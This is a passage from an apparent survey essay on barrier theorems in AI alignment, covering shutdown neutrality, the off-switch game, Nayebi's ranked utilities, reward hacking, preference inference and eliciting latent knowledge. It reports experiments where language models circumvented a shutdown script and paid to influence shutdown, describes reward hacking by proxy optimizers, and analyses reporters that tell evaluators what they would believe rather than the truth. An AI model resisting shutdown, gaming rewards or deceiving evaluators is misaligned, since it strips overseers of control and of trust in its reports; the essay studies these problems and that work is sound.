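For example, suppose an agent that leaves its button alone is equally likely to have a short run, in which it finds 4 facts, or a long run, in which it finds 10. Preventing a press would mean finding one fact fewer in either case, but would raise the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary maximizer prevents the press because that raises the expected number of facts from 7 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. It leaves the button alone because 4 is more than 3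 and 10 is more than 9.

By the same comparison, a neutral agent won't repair a broken button if doing so would leave it with 0.01 fewer facts in a run of either length, unless it has some other reason to. The proposal therefore shares a weakness with utility indifference, although Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is narrower than corrigibility and doesn't require repairs. A neutral agent might also build helpers that aren't neutral, but it wouldn't give up anything extra to hide them.

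In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to be neutral about how long they run before shutdown. The agents acted in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Some squares contain a button that delays shutdown. The reward for collecting coins shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. The researchers measured "neutrality", which is highest when the agent chooses each length equally often, and "usefulness", the share of available coins it collects for the length it chose. The agents learned to do well on both.

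*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the agent's moves, and to language models. On grids not seen in training, usefulness was 11% or 18% higher than with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues also designed a test for language models, unlike the training tasks, in which a model could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. The average probability that it did so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

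The drop from 59% to 1% overstates the improvement, because a model can produce it just by having its probabilities fall below those of another option. An average probability of 0.30 is still far too high for an agent that is supposed to leave decisions about its shutdown to people. A post by the same team, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for four language models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower on a second test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain. So the training changes behaviour in unfamiliar settings, but not yet reliably.

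Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality reduces performance too much. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two. An ordinary agent presses the button that delays shutdown and collects two, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, although with two equally likely lengths the loss is never more than half of the best total. The higher usefulness scores don't refute this objection, because they count only the coins available for the length the agent chose.

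Part of this loss comes from the goal, since an agent that lets people decide how long it runs can't extend that time whenever there are more coins to collect. Thorstad's objection is stronger for interruptions that nobody intended. If a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a neutral robot wouldn't make a special effort to recharge.

### Would an agent listen to a request?

Thorstad also argues that the First Theorem leaves out people's ability to tell an agent why they want it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would end badly, so an agent that hears one may no longer prefer to keep running. An agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason not to evade the request, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Both are legitimate ways around the theorem, but they require an agent that already cares about the right things to some extent, and people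 want an off switch mainly for agents that don't. Thorstad replies that an agent needn't be perfectly aligned to heed a warning of catastrophe. That is a fair point about what is likely, but it doesn't provide the assurance Thornley is looking for.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) develops the idea that a person's request is evidence about what is best for them. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

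Whether the robot waits depends on how its own uncertainty compares with the person's reliability. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting only 8.5, so it bypasses the off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) gave a more general analysis, replacing assumptions about the person and the robot's beliefs that they considered unrealistic.

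A more serious problem is that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's "internal satisfaction" and expect it to stop if they complain. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but so confident that drugging people is right that it resists shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which agents that learn people's values from an incorrect reward model violate each of the first four requirements. The off-switch game therefore shows that an agent can have a reason to accept shutdown, but not that it will still have one when its designers have made a mistake.

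Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown script. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the script 88% to 95% of the time. When a prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Some of the resistance therefore came from unclear instructions, and none of the tasks involved serious harm. The experiment doesn't show whether any of these models meets Thornley's conditions.

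*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a person. Its title lists the robot's uncertainty, Thornley's incomplete preferences, and non-Archimedean utilities, in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

### Nayebi's ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of that third idea to build an agent that provably meets the requirements in a simple model. Nayebi had earlier proved a lower bound on the communication needed to agree on many values, and chose corrigibility partly because it requires agreement on only a few.

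The paper begins with a negative result about agents that maximize a single stream of reward. Such an agent can switch itself off, which earns 0 forever, or tamper with its reward, which earns more than twice the best ordinary reward at every later step. Some disasters also earn a small positive reward, because the designers specified the reward badly. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of this kind. This is a barrier to a technique, but it depends heavily on its assumptions, which fix the value of shutdown at 0 and make tampering extremely rewarding.

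Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. Deference: it waits for a person's decision.
2. Switch access: it keeps the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: it says only true things.
4. Low impact: it avoids irreversible side effects.
5. Task: it does its job.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose that the value of the task lies between −10 and 10, and that any action with side effects loses at least half a point on low impact. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Deference scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission, so bypassing the person loses 146 points. The most the agent could gain in return is 84 on truthfulness, 41 on impact and 20 on the task, for a total of 145. (Waiting already gets the best score on switch access.)

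Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of the off-switch game, an agent following any optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, minimizes its impact and only then pursues the task. This holds even if the person is irrational, which is an advantage over the original game. Another theorem gives a weaker guarantee for many rounds and for agents that create new agents.

However, the weighted sum is still a single number. The construction avoids the negative result by changing what that number rewards, not by having five parts. The one-round game also gives the agent no way to tamper with its reward.

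If the agent learns its utilities from data, the guarantee also requires it to learn them very accurately. Nayebi bounds the probability of failure by a constant times the error. With the weights above and a perfect planner, the bound is about 12% if the learned total is never off by more than 0.01. If the error can reach 0.1, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Larger safety weights would widen the margins, but they would also magnify errors in the utilities they multiply.

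Nayebi proves that a corrigible policy can do more harm than good and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. For example, an agent that always waits for permission will still do damage if the person approves harmful actions. To prove that the five utilities produce a net benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the agent off whenever the evidence favours doing so, and that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average.

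The paper itself proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent, after an attacker has modified it, will ever violate corrigibility. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, it doesn't prevent anyone from building a corrigible agent. Nayebi also shows that checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible.

Nayebi calls this the first implementable framework for corrigibility with guarantees over many steps when the agent sees only part of its environment. Holtman (2019) had already designed a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect key parts of it, which utility indifference failed to provide.

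### Is corrigibility "anti-natural"?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, has since called corrigibility "anti-natural", meaning roughly that it goes against the kind of reasoning that makes an agent good at achieving goals. None of the theorems above proves this. Thornley's theorems and Nayebi's result about single rewards block techniques, and the only results here that block a goal outright concern a strict reading of requirement 5 and the verification of arbitrary agents. A theorem that no competent agent is corrigible would have to exclude the agents that Holtman and Nayebi constructed. A theorem supporting Yudkowsky's claim would instead have to show that training is unlikely to produce corrigible agents, or that corrigibility makes agents much less competent.

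*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves something close to the first version. It considers an agent in a new situation, where the agent can shut down or move to states it never visited in training. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a function that favours staying on. With nine such states, at most one reward function in ten favours shutdown. If every reward function that fits the training data is equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

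Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems generalize. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from the effects of most rearrangements of its values. Complexity theory has a similar gap. Almost every Boolean function needs enormous circuits, but that doesn't show that any particular function does. Designers don't choose an agent's values at random, just as programmers don't choose functions at random. A convincing theorem would need to describe realistically which agents training produces and show that corrigible ones become rarer as ability increases, even when developers train for corrigibility.

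The second version would set a lower bound on how much an agent must lose by being corrigible. Thornley's Third Theorem and Thorstad's example with the coins both point in this direction. The theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence their shutdown. But the bound would have to exclude whatever an agent could gain by escaping a shutdown that people want, or the theorem would be trivial. The remaining loss includes what the agent gives up to keep the button working and to build helpers that obey it. On the building site, that loss was 0.01 out of 10, and nobody has proved that it must grow as agents become more capable.

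## Are there barrier theorems for value specification?

Value specification means giving an AI system an objective that captures what people want. Nobody knows how to write down such an objective in full, so developers try to learn it from people's behaviour and judgements, or use a simpler objective that roughly matches it. There are theorems about the limits of both approaches.

### Inferring values from behaviour

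Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behavior to infer their reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The usual methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. But people make systematic mistakes, and someone who fails at a task may not have wanted to fail. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

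They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose that Ana always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Ana's planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helper should bring her |
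|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Tea |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Coffee |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching Ana in more situations doesn't help, because minimizing −R produces the same behaviour as maximizing R everywhere. Asking her doesn't help either, because saying "I prefer tea" is another action that the minimizing planner would choose. Every reward function fits every behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards.

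A helper who brings tea loses 2, the largest possible loss, if the second explanation is right. A helper who tosses a coin loses 1 on average under either of the first two explanations. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

Results like this usually no longer hold if we prefer simpler explanations. For instance, many rules generate 2, 4, 6, 8, but "add 2" is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. This preference can't distinguish R from −R, because adding two minus signs turns the explanation that uses R into the one that uses −R.

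The simplest explanations are also bad ones. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. One explanation close to this minimum gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. It implies that nobody makes mistakes. If Ana forgets her umbrella, it implies that she wanted to leave it behind and that a helper should make sure she does so again.

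A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but their result about −R doesn't depend on it.

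An explanation's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the sensible explanation and every alternative takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which basic operations such as negation have short programs. Even a small difference in length could matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, as in the standard simplicity prior, a 10-bit difference makes the shorter one about 1,000 times as likely. But changing "highest" to "lowest" in a program may not add any bits, so relying on a difference in length would be rash.

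A better objection is that the theorem rules out few real proposals. It blocks only inference from behaviour that assumes nothing about rationality beyond a general preference for simplicity. Practical methods assume that people are roughly rational, which excludes the minimizing planner. The theorem doesn't block these methods, but it shows that part of their answer comes from this assumption rather than from the data.

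The way out is to add assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. Weak assumptions may not be enough. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, for example, rules out the minimizing planner but not the explanation in which nobody ever errs. Stronger assumptions raise the question of whose to use. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Other researchers have changed people's reports of their own values by reordering survey questions.

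### Optimizing an imperfect reward

Optimizing a proxy reward function can go wrong even when the proxy is close to the true reward function. In one racing game, an AI-controlled boat went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. They call a proxy hackable if some change in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward.

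Their example is a robot that earns a reward for each room it cleans. The table gives the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order, and applies to a robot that never acts at random.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The kitchen can at most make up for one other room. |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic over the other two rooms together. |
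| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one. |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy favours the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, over the kitchen, worth 3. |

If the robot can act at random, the proxy in the first row becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true measure.

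Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is short for agents that can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow.

1. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both.
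2. An agent can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Raising λ from 0 to 1 takes both rewards smoothly from their lowest values to their highest.
3. Any other policy therefore earns the same true reward as some mixture, say λ = 0.3, and the same proxy reward as some mixture, say λ = 0.5.
4. The mixture with λ = 0.4 then earns more true reward than that policy but less proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable after all.
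5. To avoid this contradiction, the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Agents whose actions depend only on their current situation can't remember a coin toss, so the proof for them takes more work. It uses the fact that expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains every small variation of at least one of its members, so it still applies to the set of nearly optimal policies and to the set of nearly deterministic ones.

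If the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that ranks some pair of policies the other way, and stopping when two policies that the true reward ranked differently first become tied. The resulting proxy treats those two policies as equal but reverses none of the true reward's rankings.

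This is less useful than it sounds, because the construction starts from the true reward, which developers lack. A computer that stores probabilities with limited precision can represent only finitely many policies, but any given proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward becomes hackable once the precision is high enough.

The main weakness of the theorem is its strict definition of safety. In the first row of the table, every policy that maximizes the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, so it earns at least 2 of the 3 available points. Random policies make that proxy hackable, but a successful optimizer doesn't end up with a bad policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, even though a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would make its reward hackable. They also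 cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. If the cleaning robot's base policy is to clean each room half the time, it earns an average true reward of 1.5. Maximizing the first proxy earns at least 2, so it isn't reward hacking under this definition.

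The 2022 theorem thus blocks one technique, optimizing a proxy over an unrestricted set of policies. It does so only for developers who want a guarantee that more proxy reward never means less true reward. Skalse and colleagues make the stronger claim that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which doesn't follow from hackability alone. Their alternatives include limiting how hard a system optimizes and training it to imitate people.

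A theorem about how much true reward an agent loses would be more informative, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved one in 2020. If the proxy leaves out some things people value, optimizing it can push the true reward arbitrarily low, provided that each good has diminishing returns and that increasing it requires giving up more and more of the others.

### Agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about many objectives. The model has three sizes:

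- M is the number of tasks, each with its own objective, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy.
- N is the number of agents, counting both people and AI systems.
- D is the number of states of the world on which each objective can depend.

An objective gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents have different information about the state and may start with different beliefs about it. They exchange messages until, on every task, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so Nayebi argues that whatever is hard for them is at least as hard for real people and machines.

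Under Nayebi's most general bound, any method of communication needs on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits in the worst case. The often-quoted bound of M·N²·D applies only to a narrower family of methods.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier and longer version, contains the proof of the general bound. Each agent holds a random n-bit number, and the objective is the sum of all the numbers divided by 2^(n+1). If one agent sends another t bits about its number, the two agree to within ε with probability at most 2ε·2^t. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, t must be at least 5.57. The proof then multiplies this minimum by the number of pairs of agents, N(N − 1)/2, and by M.

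Multiplying by the number of pairs is a mistake, because one message can help many pairs agree. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, so the proof implies they need about 2.8 million bits per task. But they could choose one agent as a hub. Each of the others sends the hub its share of the sum, rounded to fit into 17 bits, and the hub sends each of them the rounded total in another 17 bits. All 1,000 agree to within 0.01 after about 34,000 bits. In general this method takes on the order of N·log(N/ε) bits per task, so the N² bound is false for the function used to prove it. The argument does show that every agent must send about log(1/ε) bits per task, which gives a bound of M·N·log(1/ε).

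The corrected bound still grows with the number of values, which Nayebi emphasizes, but it isn't large. For 1,000 agents and 1,000 values, it is about 5.6 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes. Even the uncorrected total would be about 350 megabytes. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" holds only if M, the number of values, is astronomically large, for example with a separate objective for each of exponentially many states. The proof also gives every task its own independent numbers, so agreement on one objective gives no information about the others. Human values overlap much more than that. For example, someone who objects to one kind of lie probably objects to most kinds.

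The number of states could make agreement far more expensive. For the narrower family, Nayebi states a bound of

M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If ν is fixed, this grows like M·N²·D. Nayebi's algorithm for reaching agreement shows where such a quantity can come from. Each agent starts with groups of states that it can't tell apart, and an informative message splits one of these groups. The agents may need about N·D splits in total before a single set of initial beliefs could account for all their current ones. If they can pass messages only around a ring, each split may take about N messages, which makes N²·D for each task.

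If a state consists of 20 yes-or-no features, D is 1,048,576. With 5 tasks, 10 agents and ν = 0.5, the bound is then about 262 million bits, ignoring a constant factor. With 100 features, the bound exceeds 10^32 bits.

However, this bound is a barrier only to methods in which the agents first arrive at shared initial beliefs in a particular way, and in which each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. Nayebi considers the second condition natural because real agents update their beliefs gradually. But it excludes exact yes-or-no answers, a very ordinary way of communicating, because they rule some states out completely. Twenty such answers can pick out one state from 1,048,576.

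Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because agents that learn by sampling will miss rare dangerous states. This conclusion rests on a theorem that such agents need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover a difference of size ν between their beliefs. If ν is e^(−D), where D is the number of states, then 20 states require about 485 million samples. But a difference that small barely changes the initial expected value of an objective between 0 and 1, so it matters mainly where a single rare event would be catastrophic. Nayebi also cites a number of steps far greater than the number of atoms in the universe, but this is an upper bound for one algorithm and doesn't show that any agents need that many.

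A deeper problem is that all the agents share the same objectives and differ only in their beliefs about the state. They can also agree on a value that is wrong. Nayebi's practical advice, to choose a few values that people can agree on, is sensible anyway, and it led to Nayebi's work on corrigibility. The general bound applies to every method of communication, so it sets a minimum amount of communication for reaching the goal instead of ruling out a particular technique. That minimum is low unless the number of independent values is enormous.

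### When people want different things

Disagreement among people about the objectives themselves is a different problem, which voting theorists have studied for much longer. It arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. Raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and training then favours answers with a high reward.

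Suppose three of five raters rank answers A, B, C in that order, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But if raters compare every pair equally often, the usual fitting method ranks answers by their total number of wins. A wins 3 + 3 = 6 comparisons and B wins 2 + 5 = 7, so B gets the highest reward. If the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have received the highest reward.

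Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better formula can't remove every problem of this kind. He studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Any such rule that respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options using only people's preferences between those two, must always follow one particular person's preferences. This is an impossibility theorem about the goal, since it holds however developers compute the rule.

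The best objection to Arrow's assumptions is that they demand too much. They require the rule to handle every possible combination of rankings without using information about how strongly people feel. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking for any odd number of people if their views lie along a single scale, such as from cautious to permissive, and each person prefers options closer to their own position. A language model may not need a group ranking, because it can often answer different people differently.

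In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues propose a newer "Alignment Trilemma", which states that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse human values to within ε, use only polynomial amounts of data and computation, and remain robust to attacks and changed conditions. A proof would apply only to RLHF, not to value specification in general. Developers could also relax the first demand by representing only a few broad groups of people, though the system would then fail to represent people whose values fit none of those groups.

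## Is there a barrier theorem for eliciting latent knowledge?

People who train an AI system can reliably reward only the answers they can judge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that would work even in the worst case. They argued informally that one obvious family of methods can't be relied on, and in 2026 other researchers turned a version of that argument into a theorem.

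### The diamond and the two reporters

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system contains a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose video looks good to them.

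Some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and the predicted video would still look good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have worked out in some form that the swap would happen, so it seems to "know" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the model, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

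People can train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and videos to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

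| What happens | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a fake that no one could detect | No | Yes | No |

### The argument from equal answers

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the cases that people label, y₁, …, yₙ their labels, and r(x) a reporter's answer in case x. Any loss computed from those answers has the form

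L(r) = F(r(x₁), …, r(xₙ), y₁, …, yₙ).

If the translator and the simulator give the same answer in each of the n cases, F receives the same inputs for both, so their losses are equal for every choice of F and n. More labels would help only if at least one came from a case where the two reporters differ, and those are the cases that fool people.

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. Suppose that people label 1,000 cases and a reflection in the glass misleads them in 10. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 990, so the simulator now has the lower loss.

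This argument has the same form as Selberg's example of two sets of numbers that no sieve can distinguish. It shows that a low loss in the cases people can label cannot by itself guarantee honesty. Training might still produce the translator, since gradient descent, the usual method for reducing a network's loss, may reach one of two equally good solutions more easily than the other. The argument also does not rule out methods that penalise a reporter's complexity or running time, check its answers in cases nobody has labelled, or use the model's internals.

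### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a way the predictor might work and a bad reporter that the strategy might then produce. The strategy fails unless the builder can show that this scenario is implausible. One plausible scenario is enough to rule out a strategy, just as one oracle is enough to rule out a relativizing proof.

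The first proposals are meant to let people label more cases. A trusted person could operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits the ninth. The operator can label the case correctly even if an observer who didn't think of that flaw would be fooled. Such labels rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a more careful observer who checks for all 100 flaws. The second reporter still fails when the AI system exploits a flaw that depends on physics nobody understands.

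AI assistants could teach people more, perhaps through debate, but the breaker can give the same reply as long as the predictor has learned something that people and their assistants can't learn with comparable resources. People could also adopt the best predictive model that a search can find. But that model might have no variable that means "diamond", and then they could predict the video but not label it. Christiano and colleagues call matching a model's concepts to human ones "ontology identification".

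The next proposals add a penalty to the loss, so that it no longer depends only on the answers.

- **Complexity.** A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only definitions of some concepts. But the translator grows with the predictor, and the simulator doesn't. Suppose that a simulator takes a billion parameters. A translator might take a million if the predictor tracks solid objects and ten billion if it tracks atoms, and in the second case the penalty favours the simulator.
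- **Computing time.** If the predictor has 10^13 variables, a translator may have to consult a great many of them to answer one question. This counterexample is less convincing, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work while a simulator has to do the human's reasoning from scratch. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of training questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.
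- **Use of late results.** A simulator needs the finished video, but the predictor may work out where the diamond is much earlier, so one could penalize reporters that wait for the video. Now imagine a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is done, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it is. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either fact will sometimes finish before an honest one.
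- **Working with many predictors.** A translator fits one predictor, while a simulator, which needs only the actions and the videos, fits many. But a simulator could include a test for the intended predictor and give nonsense answers for all others. The test is cheap if the predictor has a short description, as a model built from a few physical laws might.

Consistency checks use answers in cases without labels, so the argument from equal answers doesn't cover them. Given two nearly identical plans that both involve tampering, a simulator reports it only in the plan where people would notice it, and that difference looks suspicious. The breaker replies that a more elaborate reporter could choose answers that pass every check people can apply, but Christiano and colleagues admit this reply is "very far from watertight".

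These counterexamples are not theorems. Most show that a penalty could fail for some imaginable predictor, but not that anyone would train such a predictor. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### What does a model know?

A theorem about ELK needs a definition of what a model knows. The 2021 report doesn't have one and relies on clear cases instead. In a clear case, the question is about something concrete, the model understands how people use the words, and some feature of the model's computation tracks the truth and improves its predictions by doing so. The fake diamond meets all of these conditions. Christiano and colleagues did not expect a formal definition until somebody had solved the problem.

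Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proposed one anyway. They describe the world as a graph of variables and the causal links between them, and an agent's beliefs as its own version of that graph. An answer is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely given its observations. If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is gone, then "gone" is the honest answer, even if the diamond is actually there.

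Their main theorem has three conditions:

1. Training rewards answers that match an evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that do as well as possible in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce, instead of an honest agent, one that reports what the evaluator would believe. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, like those caused by the reflection in the glass, every agent that always chooses the best-rewarded answer simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an honest agent may still earn the most reward.

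Despite the paper's title, the main result is a barrier theorem. The goal is a capable and honest agent, the family consists of the indifferent strategies, and the proof shows that no strategy in the family can guarantee the goal. But the proof depends almost entirely on the third condition. If a strategy may produce any top-scoring agent, and a simulator is one of them, the conclusion follows almost immediately.

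The abstract makes a stronger claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. But such a strategy could break ties in a fixed way that might happen to favour honesty. Any preference between equally good agents is enough to put a strategy outside the family the theorem covers. The difficulty is finding a preference that reliably selects the honest agent, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that is.

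Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which removes ontology identification from the problem. If a predictor tracks atoms and has no variable for the diamond, their definition of honesty does not apply.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes a way to influence how a model generalizes. Developers would train a language model under evaluators of varying quality, condition it on that quality, and, once it is deployed, ask it for output that an ideal evaluator would approve. But none of the training labels come from an ideal evaluator, so a model could match every real evaluator and still respond to that request by simulating a very careful person, much like the reporter that checks all 100 flaws.

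### Could a barrier cover a model's internals too?

Neither the argument from equal answers nor the 2026 theorem covers methods that examine the predictor's internals. A barrier theorem for those methods would have to show that no efficient program can tell whether a video looks good because the diamond is safe or because of tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks to number theory for an example of two mechanisms that no efficient program can distinguish.

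The Fermat test looks for evidence that n is prime by choosing a number a and checking whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. 2^17 = 131,072 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 17, but 2^15 = 32,768 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 isn't prime either, yet it passes for every a, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, just as a camera can show a diamond for two.

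The two reasons can be told apart. If 561 were prime, only 1 and −1 would have squares that leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. The Rabin–Miller test finds this extra square root by computing smaller powers such as 2^140, which leaves remainder 67. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had a fast test that Carmichael numbers fail, and training might likewise find a good predictor without finding a way to recognise tampering.

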